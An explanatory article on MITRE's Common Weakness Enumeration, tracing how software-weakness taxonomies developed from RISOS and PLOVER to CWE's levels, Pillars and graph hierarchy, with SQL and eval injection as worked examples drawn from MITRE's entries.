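# Common Weakness Enumeration and how taxonomies of software weaknesses are built

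## What a software weakness is and what the CWE list contains

Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the kinds of mistake that lead to security flaws in software and hardware. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains the list, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Anyone may use it for free, including commercially. MITRE released the first version in 2006, building on its earlier working list, PLOVER, and added hardware in 2020, according to MITRE's *History*.

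Every item on the list has a number and a name. CWE-798, for example, is "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which means that a programmer has written a password or key into the source code, where an administrator cannot change it. People who find the same mistake in unrelated products can use the same number to refer to it.

### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and impact

Suppose a web page lets a logged-in user search for items that he or she owns. The program behind the page takes the text from the search box and pastes it into a query written in SQL, the language that most databases accept. If the user types "lamp", the database looks for rows in which the owner is that user and the item name is "lamp". MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this kind of mistake, works through what happens when a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after "name" ends the piece of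 text early, and the database treats what follows as part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a';
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the query returns a row if it belongs to wiley and has the name "name", or if the letter a equals itself. The second condition is always true, so the page shows wiley everyone's items.

The *weakness* here is that the program builds its query by mixing outside text into a command without making sure that the database will treat the text as data. MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The definition mentions no particular product, and many programmers can make the same mistake independently.

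A *vulnerability* is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. CVE-2025-62385, for example, is a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint Manager, a product for administering an organisation's computers. It allows a remote attacker who has logged in to read arbitrary data from the database. The advisory on the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links the flaw to CWE-89.

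The *attack* is wiley typing a string made to change the query. MITRE keeps a separate list of attack methods, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). The *impact* is the harm that follows, in this case the disclosure of other people's data. A different attack on the same weakness can have a different impact. If wiley types `name'; DELETE FROM items; --`, a database server that accepts several statements at once, such as Microsoft SQL Server 2000, deletes every row in the `items` table. An Oracle database returns an error instead. In a login form, the same weakness may let an attacker log in as another user without the password.

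MITRE's *CWE Glossary* also divides SQL injection into four points in the running of the program. The program reads the input at the interaction point. The weakness lies at the crossover point, where the program checks the input incorrectly, and from there on the text lacks a property that the programmer assumes it has. At the trigger point, the program inserts the text into the query and sends the query to the database server, after which the software can no longer avoid violating its security policy. Any harm occurs at the activation point, when the server processes the query.

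Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. MITRE notes in CWE-89 that "SQL injection" is an attack-oriented phrase. The entry's official name, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", describes the mistake instead. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said in an interview for Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that one of the biggest difficulties for newcomers is telling a vulnerability from its underlying weakness. They tend to classify by outcome, choosing an entry that describes what the attacker gained rather than what the programmer did wrong.

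### Who produces the data

Most of what is known about how often a weakness occurs comes from public records of vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps one CVE Record for each vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* define a CNA as an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers and publish CVE Records within an agreed scope. The CNA is often the company that makes the product. If the maker has no CNA, MITRE usually publishes the record as the "CNA of last resort". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, recruits and trains CNAs within its own part of the program.

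When a CNA publishes a vulnerability record, it can name the CWE entry behind the vulnerability. Summers told Help Net Security that CNAs now do this for a growing majority of records, and he thinks their choices are generally better than an outsider's because a CNA knows the product and can examine it. This is plausible, though a CNA with access to the code may still not know CWE well.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes in CVE Records after they are published. NIST analysts have historically given each record a CWE assignment, standardised names for the affected products, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A high score means that exploitation would be serious, whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

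The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which CISA has published since 2021, provides evidence of exploitation. A weakness can rank quite differently by severity than by exploitation. SQL injection came second in the 2025 CWE Top 25, MITRE's annual ranking by frequency and average CVSS score, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which applied the same scoring to 182 records from the KEV catalog, left it outside the top ten. MITRE suggests several possible reasons for such gaps but does not test them. Code scanners may find some weaknesses more easily, attackers may prefer flaws with the most useful results, such as running their own code, and defenders may detect some kinds of exploitation better than others. Attackers do exploit SQL injection, since three of the example vulnerabilities in its CWE entry, CWE-89, carry a note that they appear in the KEV catalog.

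On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped analysing every NVD record in depth, according to ThaiCERT's *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026). Reports of vulnerabilities had risen by 263%, and NIST could not keep up. It now fully analyses only records that meet one of three criteria, one of which is being listed in the KEV catalog. According to The Hacker News' *NIST limits CVE enrichment* (2026), NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has given one, and it marked unanalysed records from before 1 March 2026 as "Not Scheduled", except for those in the KEV catalog. For many vulnerabilities, the CNA's choice of CWE entry may therefore be the only one on record, with no second analyst to correct it.

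### What one entry holds

CWE-89 has been on the list since the first drafts of 2006 and is one of the fuller entries. In version 4.20 its main parts were these:

| Part | Content in CWE-89 |
|---|---|
| Definition | The product builds an SQL command from outside input and does not neutralise, or wrongly neutralises, elements that could alter the command |
| Level | Base, the third of four levels from general to specific |
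| Relationships | Parent: CWE-943, the same mistake in data queries of any kind. Child: CWE-564, SQL injection in programs that use Hibernate, a Java database library |
| Consequences | Reading or changing data, running commands, bypassing login or access control |
| Mitigations | Parameterised queries, vetted libraries, minimal privileges, output encoding, input validation, application firewalls |
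| Detection methods | Automated analysis of code, tests on the running program, manual review |
| Observed examples | Fifteen real vulnerabilities, among them injection through a chatbot message, a certificate field and a web request header |
| Mapping notes | "Allowed": analysts may assign vulnerabilities to this entry |

MITRE's *New to CWE* requires a weakness's name to include the intended behaviour and the mistake, and the affected resource and technology where relevant. In CWE-89, the behaviour is neutralisation, the resource is the special elements (characters such as the quotation mark that separate one part of a command from another), and the technology is SQL. The word "improper" describes the mistake. MITRE uses it for behaviour that is either missing or done badly, so CWE-89 covers both programs that never check their input and programs that check it with a faulty rule.

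The mitigations act at different points between mistake and harm. A parameterised query removes the weakness by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as SQL. An application firewall is meant to stop the attack, but MITRE rates its effectiveness as moderate because attackers can disguise their input and the firewall can block legitimate requests. Restricting the database account to the privileges it needs leaves the mistake in the code but limits the impact.

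MITRE also describes the limits of input validation, which programmers often try first. A rule that allows only plausible surnames will correctly accept "O'Reilly", but the apostrophe is also the character that ends a piece of text in SQL. A program that strips it out avoids the injection but records the wrong name. MITRE therefore prefers proper encoding and quoting, and treats validation as an additional layer of defence.

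The entry describes detection methods and their limitations. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can often find SQL injection by following data from the input to the query. They raise false alarms when they don't recognise that the input has been properly checked, and they miss cases where the SQL is sent by a third-party library whose code isn't available for analysis.

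The mapping notes are for people who assign vulnerabilities to entries. MITRE labels every entry Allowed, Allowed-with-Review, Discouraged or Prohibited. CWE-89 is labeled Allowed because its level is specific enough to describe a root cause. MITRE prefers specific entries, but it asks analysts to read an entry's name and description first and not to force a vulnerability into an entry that doesn't fit.

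Not all entries have this much detail. *New to CWE* lists eleven required elements, including the name, summary, examples and references, but not detection methods or mapping notes.

### The size of the list and the people who use it

CWE 5.0, which MITRE released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries in all, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The other entries have CWE numbers but are not weaknesses. They include views, which select entries for one purpose or audience, and groupings, which collect entries with something in common. MITRE called groupings "categories" before version 5.0 and renamed them because users confused categories with Classes, one of the four levels of weakness. Version 4.20, from April 2026, had 944 weaknesses and 1,450 entries, so the list grew only slightly. The data format changed more. MITRE counted major changes in 1,179 entries and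 published a parallel version, 4.21, for software that still depends on the old format.

Developers use the entries to learn which mistakes to avoid and how to correct them. Makers of code-scanning tools build their products around the listed weaknesses, and customers can use the list to compare what rival tools find. The list is also useful well beyond published vulnerabilities. Summers pointed out that much software is written for one organisation and never receives a CVE number, yet its programmers make the same mistakes. Vulnerability analysts, at CNAs and elsewhere, use CWE to record the cause of each flaw they handle.

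Regulators and other public agencies have more use for the totals. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISA reviewed two years of exploited vulnerabilities and found that 41.5% map to weaknesses that critics had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier. These included command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted directory) and hard-coded credentials. An agency could use such a figure to argue that software makers should be held responsible for these flaws. The figure's accuracy depends on how well each vulnerability was matched to a CWE entry and on whether the entries themselves were sensible.

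### The tasks of building such a list

Anyone building such a list must first choose what to classify by. The flawed search form could be classified by the programmer's mistake, the harm to the user, the technology, or the stage of development at which the error was introduced, and each choice would group it with different weaknesses. The entries then need levels and parents. MITRE places CWE-89 under CWE-943 in its view for researchers and under the broader CWE-74, "Injection", in a simplified view for published vulnerabilities, so even a familiar weakness has no single natural parent.

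Once the entries are written, analysts assign real vulnerabilities to them, sometimes from a one-sentence public description. The difficulties they encounter reveal faults in the list. Two entries occasionally cover the same flaw, and CWE 5.0 has a new relationship called "Overlaps" for such cases. Sometimes no entry fits. A working group of hardware engineers and researchers helped MITRE fill one such gap in 2026 with CWE-1461, which covers differences between the simulated and finished behaviour of a hardware design. The entries are then ranked, and any errors from the earlier steps carry over into the ranking.

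It is unclear how far this method extends to artificial intelligence. The chatbot example in CWE-89 is an easy case because an attacker's message reaches a database query, and the mistake is the same as in the search form. MITRE added a view for weaknesses in AI products in April 2026, and version 5.0 introduced a way to record the stages of AI development at which a weakness enters. Other AI failures involve no attacker and may have no identifiable faulty line of code. A catalogue of those failures has to decide again what counts as one kind of failure and what evidence would place an incident under it.

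## Choosing what to classify by

Security researchers had argued for thirty years over what to classify flaws by before MITRE released CWE in 2006. Most wanted a strict taxonomy, in which every flaw has exactly one place, as every animal does in zoology. MITRE reused much of their material but dropped that requirement.

### Tests for a taxonomy

In his textbook *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology* (1994), Edward Amoroso proposed six properties that a taxonomy of attacks should have:

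- *Mutually exclusive*: the classes do not overlap, so placing a case in one rules out all the others.
- *Exhaustive*: the classes together cover every possible case.
- *Unambiguous*: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case belongs.
- *Repeatable*: different people who classify the same case get the same result.
- *Accepted*: the classes are logical and intuitive enough for general approval.
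- *Useful*: the taxonomy gives insight into the field.

Giving several analysts the same cases and comparing their answers tests the first four criteria, at least roughly. Acceptance and usefulness depend on the users. A real taxonomy usually falls short on at least one criterion, because it simplifies its subject and the data are often poor.

The tests can also conflict, since a scheme that covers more cases may be harder to accept. One popular scheme sorts attacks by result into corruption (someone changes information without permission), leakage (information reaches the wrong person) and denial (users cannot reach a service). These three classes are easy to remember and cover most attacks, but they leave out an intruder's unauthorized use of spare computing time that slows nobody down. Peter Neumann and Donn Parker worked from accounts of actual attacks and arrived at eight categories,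 which could hold cases that the three classes missed. Amoroso found it hard to dispute a list based on real events, but he thought it less intuitive and harder to remember.

A taxonomy's usefulness also depends on who it is for. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, took the viewpoint of the system's owner, which they expected to suit more people than schemes made for developers and vendors. They wanted a classification that could be used for incident reports, statistics and warning bulletins. Using data from a realistic intrusion experiment, they classified each intrusion by both the intruder's technique and the result. They introduced the term *dimension* in discussing classification. If technique is one dimension and result another, a single intrusion gets two labels, and the classes need to be exclusive only within each dimension.

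### What the early schemes sorted by

The first large studies dealt with operating systems. In 1976 Abbott and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory published the RISOS study of three commercial systems. According to MITRE's *Sources*, a list of works that contributed to CWE, the systems and their security problems were similar enough for one classification to cover them all. The study's seven classes describe what the operating system failed to do. In "incomplete parameter validation", for instance, the system accepts a value from a program without fully checking it. In "inadequate serialization", it lets a second process intervene between two steps that should run without interruption.

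Bisbey and Hollingworth at the University of Southern California published the final report of a more ambitious project, Protection Analysis, in 1978. They wanted people with no knowledge of security to be able to find errors. An analyst would take a known flaw, remove the system-specific details to leave an abstract pattern, and then search other systems for it. Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw (2005), in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, credit the project as the first to explore automatic detection of security defects, but they also describe its failure. The procedure for turning defects into patterns was not comprehensive, and the team could not properly automate the technique. The team also never published its database of vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not repeat the classification on the same cases.

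Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, collected 50 flaws from scattered publications and documented each in an appendix. They classified each flaw by its *genesis* (how it came about), when in the system's life it was introduced, and its location in the software or hardware. Under this scheme, the flaw in the search form is inadvertent, was introduced when the code was written, and is located in an application. The time of introduction can help a manager decide which stage of development needs more checking, and the location can help a tester decide where to look.

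Landwehr and colleagues wrote that "a taxonomy is not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens," because it determines what data people record and which flaws they treat as alike. They did not choose their 50 flaws at random, so the number in each class can't be used to estimate how common that class is.

Critics objected mainly to genesis, which divides flaws into intentional and inadvertent. Intentional flaws are either malicious insertions or unintended results of deliberate design features. Further divisions produce thirteen final categories, and the malicious ones include viruses and Trojan horses (programs that hide a harmful function). *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (Weber, Karger and Paradkar, 2005) repeats an earlier critic's objection that the flaw is the defect that let a virus in, not the virus itself.

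The Internet worm of 1988 is hard to classify for the same reason. Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another, which makes it intentional, malicious and self-replicating. It entered through known bugs in Unix and VAX systems that had been introduced inadvertently. It also guessed passwords, for which the scheme has no obvious class. Landwehr and colleagues would probably have wanted to classify each part separately. This is sensible, since the worm was an attack and the bugs were weaknesses, but it still puts one incident in several classes.

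Classifying by genesis or time of introduction also requires evidence that an outside analyst may not have. Christey (2006), in *PLOVER*, the working list that preceded CWE, observed that design errors sometimes cannot be told apart from implementation errors without knowing what the developers intended. He also believed that most vulnerabilities can enter in any of several phases. For example, the code would look the same whether a programmer mistakenly left out a check on the search text or the specification never required one.

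Taimur Aslam tried to make classification more repeatable in a 1995 thesis at Purdue University. He limited himself to Unix and gave criteria for each class of fault. His main division is between coding faults, which are errors in the program itself, and emergent faults, which appear when someone installs a program with the wrong settings or runs it in an environment that its programmer did not expect. An analyst classifies a fault by answering a series of questions about it, so the result is repeatable only if different analysts give the same answers.

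### Bishop and Bailey's critique

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) held security taxonomies to the standard of biology. They define a taxonomy as a classification system that identifies each thing uniquely. Zoologists always put two animals of the same kind into the same groups, and if they number the branches of the classification tree, six numbers identify a species.

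One of their examples is a flaw in xterm, a program that provides a terminal window on Unix. The program ran with the powers of the system administrator, and it could record a session in a file that the user named. Because an administrator can write to any file, xterm first checked whether the user had permission to write to this one, and then opened it. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a symbolic link, which is an entry that points to another file. If the link pointed to the system's password file, xterm would write to that file.

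Bishop and Bailey tried to place this flaw in the classes of Protection Analysis. The answer depended on whose viewpoint they took and on how abstractly they described the events:

| Viewpoint | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The xterm process | The name came to refer to another file after the check | Improper change |
| The attacker's process | It could delete the connection between the name and the original file | Improper deallocation or deletion |
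| The operating system | Checking and opening should have been one indivisible step | Improper indivisibility |
| The operating system, described more abstractly | One process changed the directory while another was reading it | Improper sequencing |

All four descriptions are accurate. The RISOS classes and Aslam's scheme gave similar trouble.

In this example, classification fails the test of mutual exclusion because one flaw falls into four classes. It also fails the tests of ambiguity and repeatability, since two competent analysts who start from different viewpoints will disagree without either being wrong. The example does not count against exhaustiveness, because every viewpoint produced a class. The effect on usefulness is less clear. An operating system designer could offer a single operation that both checks and opens a file, while the programmer of xterm could make the program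 give up the administrator's powers before opening the file. Each would learn from a different row of the table, so the extra classes are not simply errors.

Analysts could agree on a viewpoint in advance, as Lindqvist and Jonsson did for intrusions. This should remove some of the disagreement, but the analysts would also have to agree on a level of description. The last two rows show that the level can change the answer even when the viewpoint stays the same. Anyone who needed a different viewpoint would have to classify the flaws again.

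Bishop later changed what he was classifying. In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop (1999) split each vulnerability into "primitive conditions", small facts about a system that must hold for the vulnerability to exist. He hypothesized that analysts could find vulnerabilities by looking for these conditions, and that preventing the conditions would prevent even undiscovered vulnerabilities. For xterm, one condition might be that the check and the opening are separate steps, and another that the attacker can change the directory between them.

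*Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, including Bishop, 2006) arranges such conditions in a tree and lets a vulnerability fall into several classes "without ambiguity". Making classes unambiguous is therefore a separate goal from making them exclusive. A flaw can clearly belong to four classes, as long as the analyst can establish whether each condition holds.

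### Grouping upward from cases

Most of these schemes begin with a principle, such as genesis or viewpoint, and divide flaws accordingly. This top-down design produces a small number of classes that follow a consistent rule, but the classes may be too broad for anyone who has to find a particular mistake in code. The opposite method is to collect real flaws, group similar ones and then look for a structure.

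Tsipenyuk and colleagues stayed closer to top-down design but chose their classes with programmers in mind. Borrowing terms from biology, they called their broad groups kingdoms and the specific errors within them phyla. The seven kingdoms are input validation and representation, API abuse (breaking the rules for calling another piece of software), security features, time and state, errors, code quality, and encapsulation. An eighth group, environment, covers problems outside the source code. SQL injection belongs to the first kingdom, and a gap between checking and opening a file, as in xterm, belongs to time and state. Programmers can remember seven headings and use them to recognise mistakes while they write code. However, the headings do not follow a single principle, since "security features" names a part of the program and "input validation" names something the program has to do.

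When MITRE launched the CVE list in 1999, its staff based their rough categories on the vulnerabilities they were recording. The categories worked well enough for the list, but Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007) explain that they were too broad and vague for assessing code. Cross-site scripting (getting a website to deliver an attacker's script to another user's browser) and buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) each have many variants, and someone assessing code must identify all of them.

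Steve Christey of MITRE assembled PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, and presented it at a NIST workshop in August 2005. It extended a vulnerability-finding checklist he had posted to security mailing lists. He took real vulnerabilities from the CVE list, identified the general kind of mistake behind each, and grouped similar mistakes, which gave him 290 types in 28 main groups. In his March 2006 draft, he put the number of vulnerabilities at over 1,400, while MITRE gives over 1,500 in its later history. He called the types WIFFs, for "weaknesses, idiosyncrasies, faults and flaws".

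The list's name avoided the word "vulnerability" because it already had too many meanings, and people disagreed about how serious a problem had to be to deserve it. In *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (November 2005), Martin, Christey and Jarzombek added that programs contain many mistakes that nobody can exploit, and that calling them all vulnerabilities would have made developers feel obliged to remove every one, at great expense.

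PLOVER was much more detailed than the schemes before it. Its largest group, on file and directory names, has 47 types. Slides by MITRE (2007) list twelve forms of relative path traversal, which relies on sequences such as `../`. Some forms differ only in using a backslash instead of a forward slash. This difference can matter, because a Unix program that checks for `../` becomes vulnerable to `..\` when ported to Windows. But these types describe the attacker's input more than the programmer's mistake. PLOVER distinguishes an attacker's "manipulation" from the fault in the product, so it did not fully follow its own definitions.

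Its groups also follow different principles. One holds race conditions (errors that depend on the order or timing of events), another holds the special characters of particular technologies, and a third holds problems known mainly by the attacks on them. A group for malicious code includes back doors and logic bombs, which restores part of Landwehr's genesis class. "Alternate channel race condition" appears under both channel errors and race conditions. Martin, Christey and Jarzombek admitted that they had categorised the types only in the most obvious and expedient way and expected to reorganise them.

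Christey also ran into Bishop and Bailey's problem. He called a flaw that combines several faults, attack routes or manipulations a "multi-factor vulnerability". His classic example is a program that follows a symbolic link, as xterm did. This happens because the attacker has access to the directory, can predict the file's name and can win a race between two steps, and because most programming languages offer no safe way to create a temporary file. Removing one factor usually removes the vulnerability. Such flaws could fit two or more categories, so Christey recommended using them to stress-test any classification scheme. He did not claim to have solved the problem, and he warned that nobody had closely validated PLOVER or compared it with earlier work.

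### The choice MITRE made

CWE began because large organisations wanted assurance that the software they bought was free of known types of flaw. Companies were starting to sell tools that searched code for these flaws, but they had no common terms for what their tools could find, so customers could not compare tools or check vendors' claims. Martin and colleagues proposed a list to supply these terms. They planned to define each type of flaw, link it to real vulnerabilities from the CVE list, and circulate the result until the industry reached a general consensus.

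CWE was intended to combine sources that served different readers. PLOVER offered detail and evidence, while *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* gave programmers a short set of headings. CLASP, which John Viega wrote in 2005 for the company Secure Software, is a process for addressing security early in development. *19 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, by Michael Howard, David LeBlanc and Viega, explains to developers how to correct nineteen common mistakes. All four contributed to the first release of CWE in 2006. MITRE lists twelve source taxonomies in all, including RISOS, Protection Analysis and the schemes of Landwehr and Aslam. It has also published tables that map the entries in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* and CLASP to CWE.

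No single set of exclusive classes could have preserved all these arrangements. One reader may classify a race condition in a login routine under time and state, and another under authentication. Martin and colleagues planned three tiers. The full list, probably with hundreds of entries, would serve tool vendors and researchers. A middle tier of 25 to 50 groups would serve developers and security staff, and a top tier of 5 to 10 broad classes would serve discussions that included business people. Their stated aims were simplicity and suitability for different audiences and purposes, and they did not require each flaw to have only one place.

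This made the list possible to build, because MITRE could incorporate a dozen taxonomies without first deciding which classified by the right principle, and could add a newly discovered type of mistake without reorganizing the whole tree. Buyers could also write its entries into contracts, where overlap between two entries does little harm as long as both parties know what each one covers.

The loss of exclusive classes matters when analysts count weaknesses. Christey strongly suspected that many reported cases of cross-site scripting were really signs of SQL injection. A tester enters some script, the database rejects it as a malformed query, and the page displays the database's error message with the script still in it. The script runs, so the tester reports cross-site scripting. Another analyst who looked further would report SQL injection. With exclusive classes and a rule for choosing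 the underlying mistake, only SQL injection would be correct, though an analyst who stopped at the error message would still get it wrong. In a list that allows both answers, the reported frequency of each weakness depends partly on how far each analyst looked. MITRE has had to deal with the overlaps by later adding notes and relationships between entries, while NIST returned to strictly separate classes in its Bugs Framework.

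Because CWE was built from published vulnerabilities, it also missed what the people publishing them overlooked. Christey considered configuration errors "vastly under-studied", especially in how to classify them, and noted that most reports of denial of service did not identify the underlying fault. A report that a product crashes after a flood of connections describes a real problem, but it gives the person building the list almost no basis for classifying it.

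## Arranging weaknesses into levels, parents and views

MITRE gave up mutually exclusive classes, so it needed another way to organize several hundred entries. It assigns each weakness an abstraction level, based on how general it is, and links it to broader, narrower and related weaknesses. It also arranges the entries in views for different readers. An entry has the same level in every view, but its parent can differ between views.

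### The four levels

The levels, from most general to most specific, are Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. To tell them apart, MITRE counts how many of five dimensions an entry describes:

- *Behaviour*: an action that the product takes, such as checking a password.
- *Resource*: something the product uses or changes, such as memory, a file or a cookie.
- *Property*: a characteristic of a resource or behaviour that matters to security, such as whether the product can trust a piece of input.
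- *Technology*: the type of product or system in which the mistake occurs.
- *Language*: the programming language.

MITRE's glossary gives these ranges and examples:

| Level | Dimensions | Example | What the example describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | No number given | CWE-682, Incorrect Calculation | A mistake, without saying where it occurs or what it affects |
| Class | 1 or 2 | CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption | A behaviour (consumption) that could involve any resource |
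| Base | 2 or 3 | CWE-134, Use of Externally-Controlled Format String | A behaviour (use), a resource (format string) and a property (externally controlled) |
| Variant | 3 to 5 | CWE-467, Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type | A behaviour (applying a function), a resource (pointer) and an implied language (one with pointer types) |

The format string in CWE-134 is text that tells a printing function how to lay out the values it receives. If an attacker can supply that text, the function may read or write memory it should not access. CWE-467 is a narrower mistake involving C's `sizeof`, which gives the number of bytes something occupies. A programmer who applies it to a pointer gets the size of the address instead of the size of the data stored there.

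A Base entry should be specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. A programmer reading CWE-400 learns only to limit the resources a product consumes, whereas a tester reading CWE-134 learns to look for printing functions whose format string comes from outside the product.

The ranges overlap, so counting dimensions doesn't always determine an entry's level. In MITRE's explanations, CWE-134 and CWE-467 both describe three dimensions, but CWE-134 is a Base and CWE-467 is a Variant. MITRE adds that a Variant is typically tied to a particular language or technology, which fits CWE-467, but an editor still has to judge how strong the tie must be. MITRE words the rule differently in its *CWE Mapping Guidance*, where a Pillar typically describes one or two dimensions and a Class describes two, so an entry with two dimensions could be a Pillar, a Class or a Base.

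Counting dimensions also leaves out how precise each one is. "Sensitive information" and "format string" each count as one resource, although sensitive information could be almost anything a company wants to keep secret.

### The ten Pillars

CWE had no Pillar level in its present form until fairly recently. MITRE turned ten Classes into Pillars between version 3.0 (November 2017) and version 4.0 (February 2020), according to MITRE's *Differences between Version 3.0 and Version 4.0*. They are:

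| Pillar | Name | The mistake in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-284 | Improper Access Control | The product lets someone use a resource without permission |
| CWE-435 | Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities | Two parts work correctly alone but not together |
| CWE-664 | Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | The product mishandles a resource when it creates, uses or releases it |
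| CWE-682 | Incorrect Calculation | The product computes a wrong result and then relies on it |
| CWE-691 | Insufficient Control Flow Management | Steps can run in an order or manner that the programmer did not intend |
| CWE-693 | Protection Mechanism Failure | A defence is missing, too weak or wrongly used |
| CWE-697 | Incorrect Comparison | The product compares two things wrongly when security depends on the answer |
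| CWE-703 | Improper Check or Handling of Exceptional Conditions | The product does not cope with unusual events |
| CWE-707 | Improper Neutralization | The product does not make data safe before reading them or passing them on |
| CWE-710 | Improper Adherence to Coding Standards | The programmer breaks rules for writing sound code |

The Pillars, like the headings of *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, do not follow a single principle. CWE-682 is defined by a kind of operation, CWE-435 by a relation between components, and CWE-710 by a failure to follow rules. The Pillars also overlap. Access control is a protection mechanism, so a missing permission check could reasonably go under CWE-284 or CWE-693.

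The Pillars also differ in size. Risk Based Prioritization, a practitioners' guide to working with vulnerability data, plots the hierarchy and shows that its depth ranges from four to six levels, depending on the Pillar. CWE-682 is the shallowest and has the fewest descendants.

A Pillar is itself a weakness, unlike a grouping, which can collect entries that merely share a topic. Everything under a Pillar should be a more specific form of the same mistake. This sometimes produces strange results. CWE-509, "Replicating Malicious Code (Virus or Worm)", is a child of "Trojan Horse", which is a child of "Embedded Malicious Code". Above these are "Hidden Functionality", "Incorrect Provision of Specified Functionality" and finally CWE-710, so the hierarchy classifies a worm as a failure to adhere to coding standards. Malicious code was already hard to place for Landwehr and for PLOVER because attackers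 insert it, and the Pillars have not made this easier. MITRE could move these entries into a grouping, but they would then have no parent in a hierarchy that is supposed to cover every weakness.

### From improper neutralization to eval injection

MITRE's main hierarchy is the view numbered CWE-1000. Its path to eval injection has one entry from each level:

- *CWE-707, Improper Neutralization (Pillar)*, covers any failure to make data safe. It does not limit the kind of data or the place where they are going.
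- *CWE-74, Injection (Class)*, adds a second component that interprets the product's output, and special elements in the output that can change the interpretation. SQL injection also falls under this entry.
- *CWE-94, Code Injection (Base)*, specifies that the output is program code, which the product builds partly from outside text.
- *CWE-95, Eval Injection (Variant)*, adds the way the code runs. The product gives the text to a function such as `eval`, which executes it immediately.

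MITRE's *CWE-95* names six languages in which the mistake can occur: Java, JavaScript, Python, Perl, PHP and Ruby. One of its examples is a short Python program that adds up numbers. It reads them with this line:

```
numbers = eval(input("Enter a comma-separated list of numbers: "))
```

If the user types `3, 4, 5`, `eval` turns the text into three numbers that Python can add. But `eval` will run any expression, and a malicious user could type this instead:

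```
__import__('subprocess').getoutput('rm -r *')
```

On a Unix system, the program would then delete the files in its current directory. The entry also shows a safe version, which splits the text at the commas and converts each piece to an integer, so Python never runs the user's text as code. The unsafe program fits all four entries, but the advice becomes more useful as the entries become more specific. The only advice possible at the level of CWE-707 is to handle input properly, while the advice in CWE-95 is to avoid `eval` if possible.

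Code can be injected without `eval`. In a PHP example from MITRE's *CWE-94*, a website writes visitors' messages to a file and displays them by including that file in a page. The programmer expects the file to hold only text, but PHP executes any PHP code in an included file, so a visitor can leave a message containing a system command, which the server will run each time someone views the messages. This example seems to fit CWE-96, "Static Code Injection", another child of CWE-94. A third child, CWE-1336, covers template engines, which fill in the blanks in a prepared page or document.

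CWE-95 is a Variant, but CWE-96 and CWE-1336 are both Bases like their parent. Siblings can therefore be at different levels, and a child can be at the same level as its parent.

### Why the hierarchy is a graph

CWE-94 has a second parent in the same view, CWE-913, "Improper Control of Dynamically-Managed Code Resources". This weakness covers products that fail to control the variables, functions and other parts of a program that can change while it runs. CWE-913 is a Class under CWE-664, the Pillar for mishandled resources, so code injection descends from two Pillars.

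Both placements are reasonable. The weakness in the Python program is a case of injection because outside text becomes an instruction. It is also a failure to control code, because the user gains control over what the program executes. The hierarchy is a graph, so an entry can have several parents. In a tree, an editor would have to choose one parent, and people who started from the other branch wouldn't find the entry.

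This makes totals harder to read. Someone who counts the vulnerabilities under each Pillar will count a code injection flaw twice, so the Pillar totals will add up to more than the number of flaws. The data file partly solves this by marking a "Primary" parent, which a program can follow when it needs a single path. GCVE, a vulnerability database that republishes CWE data, shows in *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')* that MITRE marks CWE-74 as the primary parent of CWE-94 and leaves CWE-913 unmarked. An editor still has to choose one parent, as in a tree, but the other stays on record.

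Some of the extra links add little. In CWE 5.0, CWE-1262, an access control weakness in the connection between software and hardware registers, is a child of both CWE-1220, "Insufficient Granularity of Access Control", and the Pillar CWE-284. CWE-1220 is itself a child of CWE-284. If CWE-1262 is a form of insufficient granularity, it already descends from the Pillar through CWE-1220, and the direct link adds no information.

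A step down the hierarchy often does not move down exactly one level, so the number of steps below a Pillar does not determine a weakness's level. CWE-14 describes a compiler that removes code meant to erase a password or other secret from memory, because the program never reads that memory again. Its path runs from the Pillar CWE-710 through two Classes and a Base before reaching the Variant. CWE-587, which covers setting a pointer to a fixed address, is a Variant directly below a Class, skipping the Base level.

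### Other relationships between weaknesses

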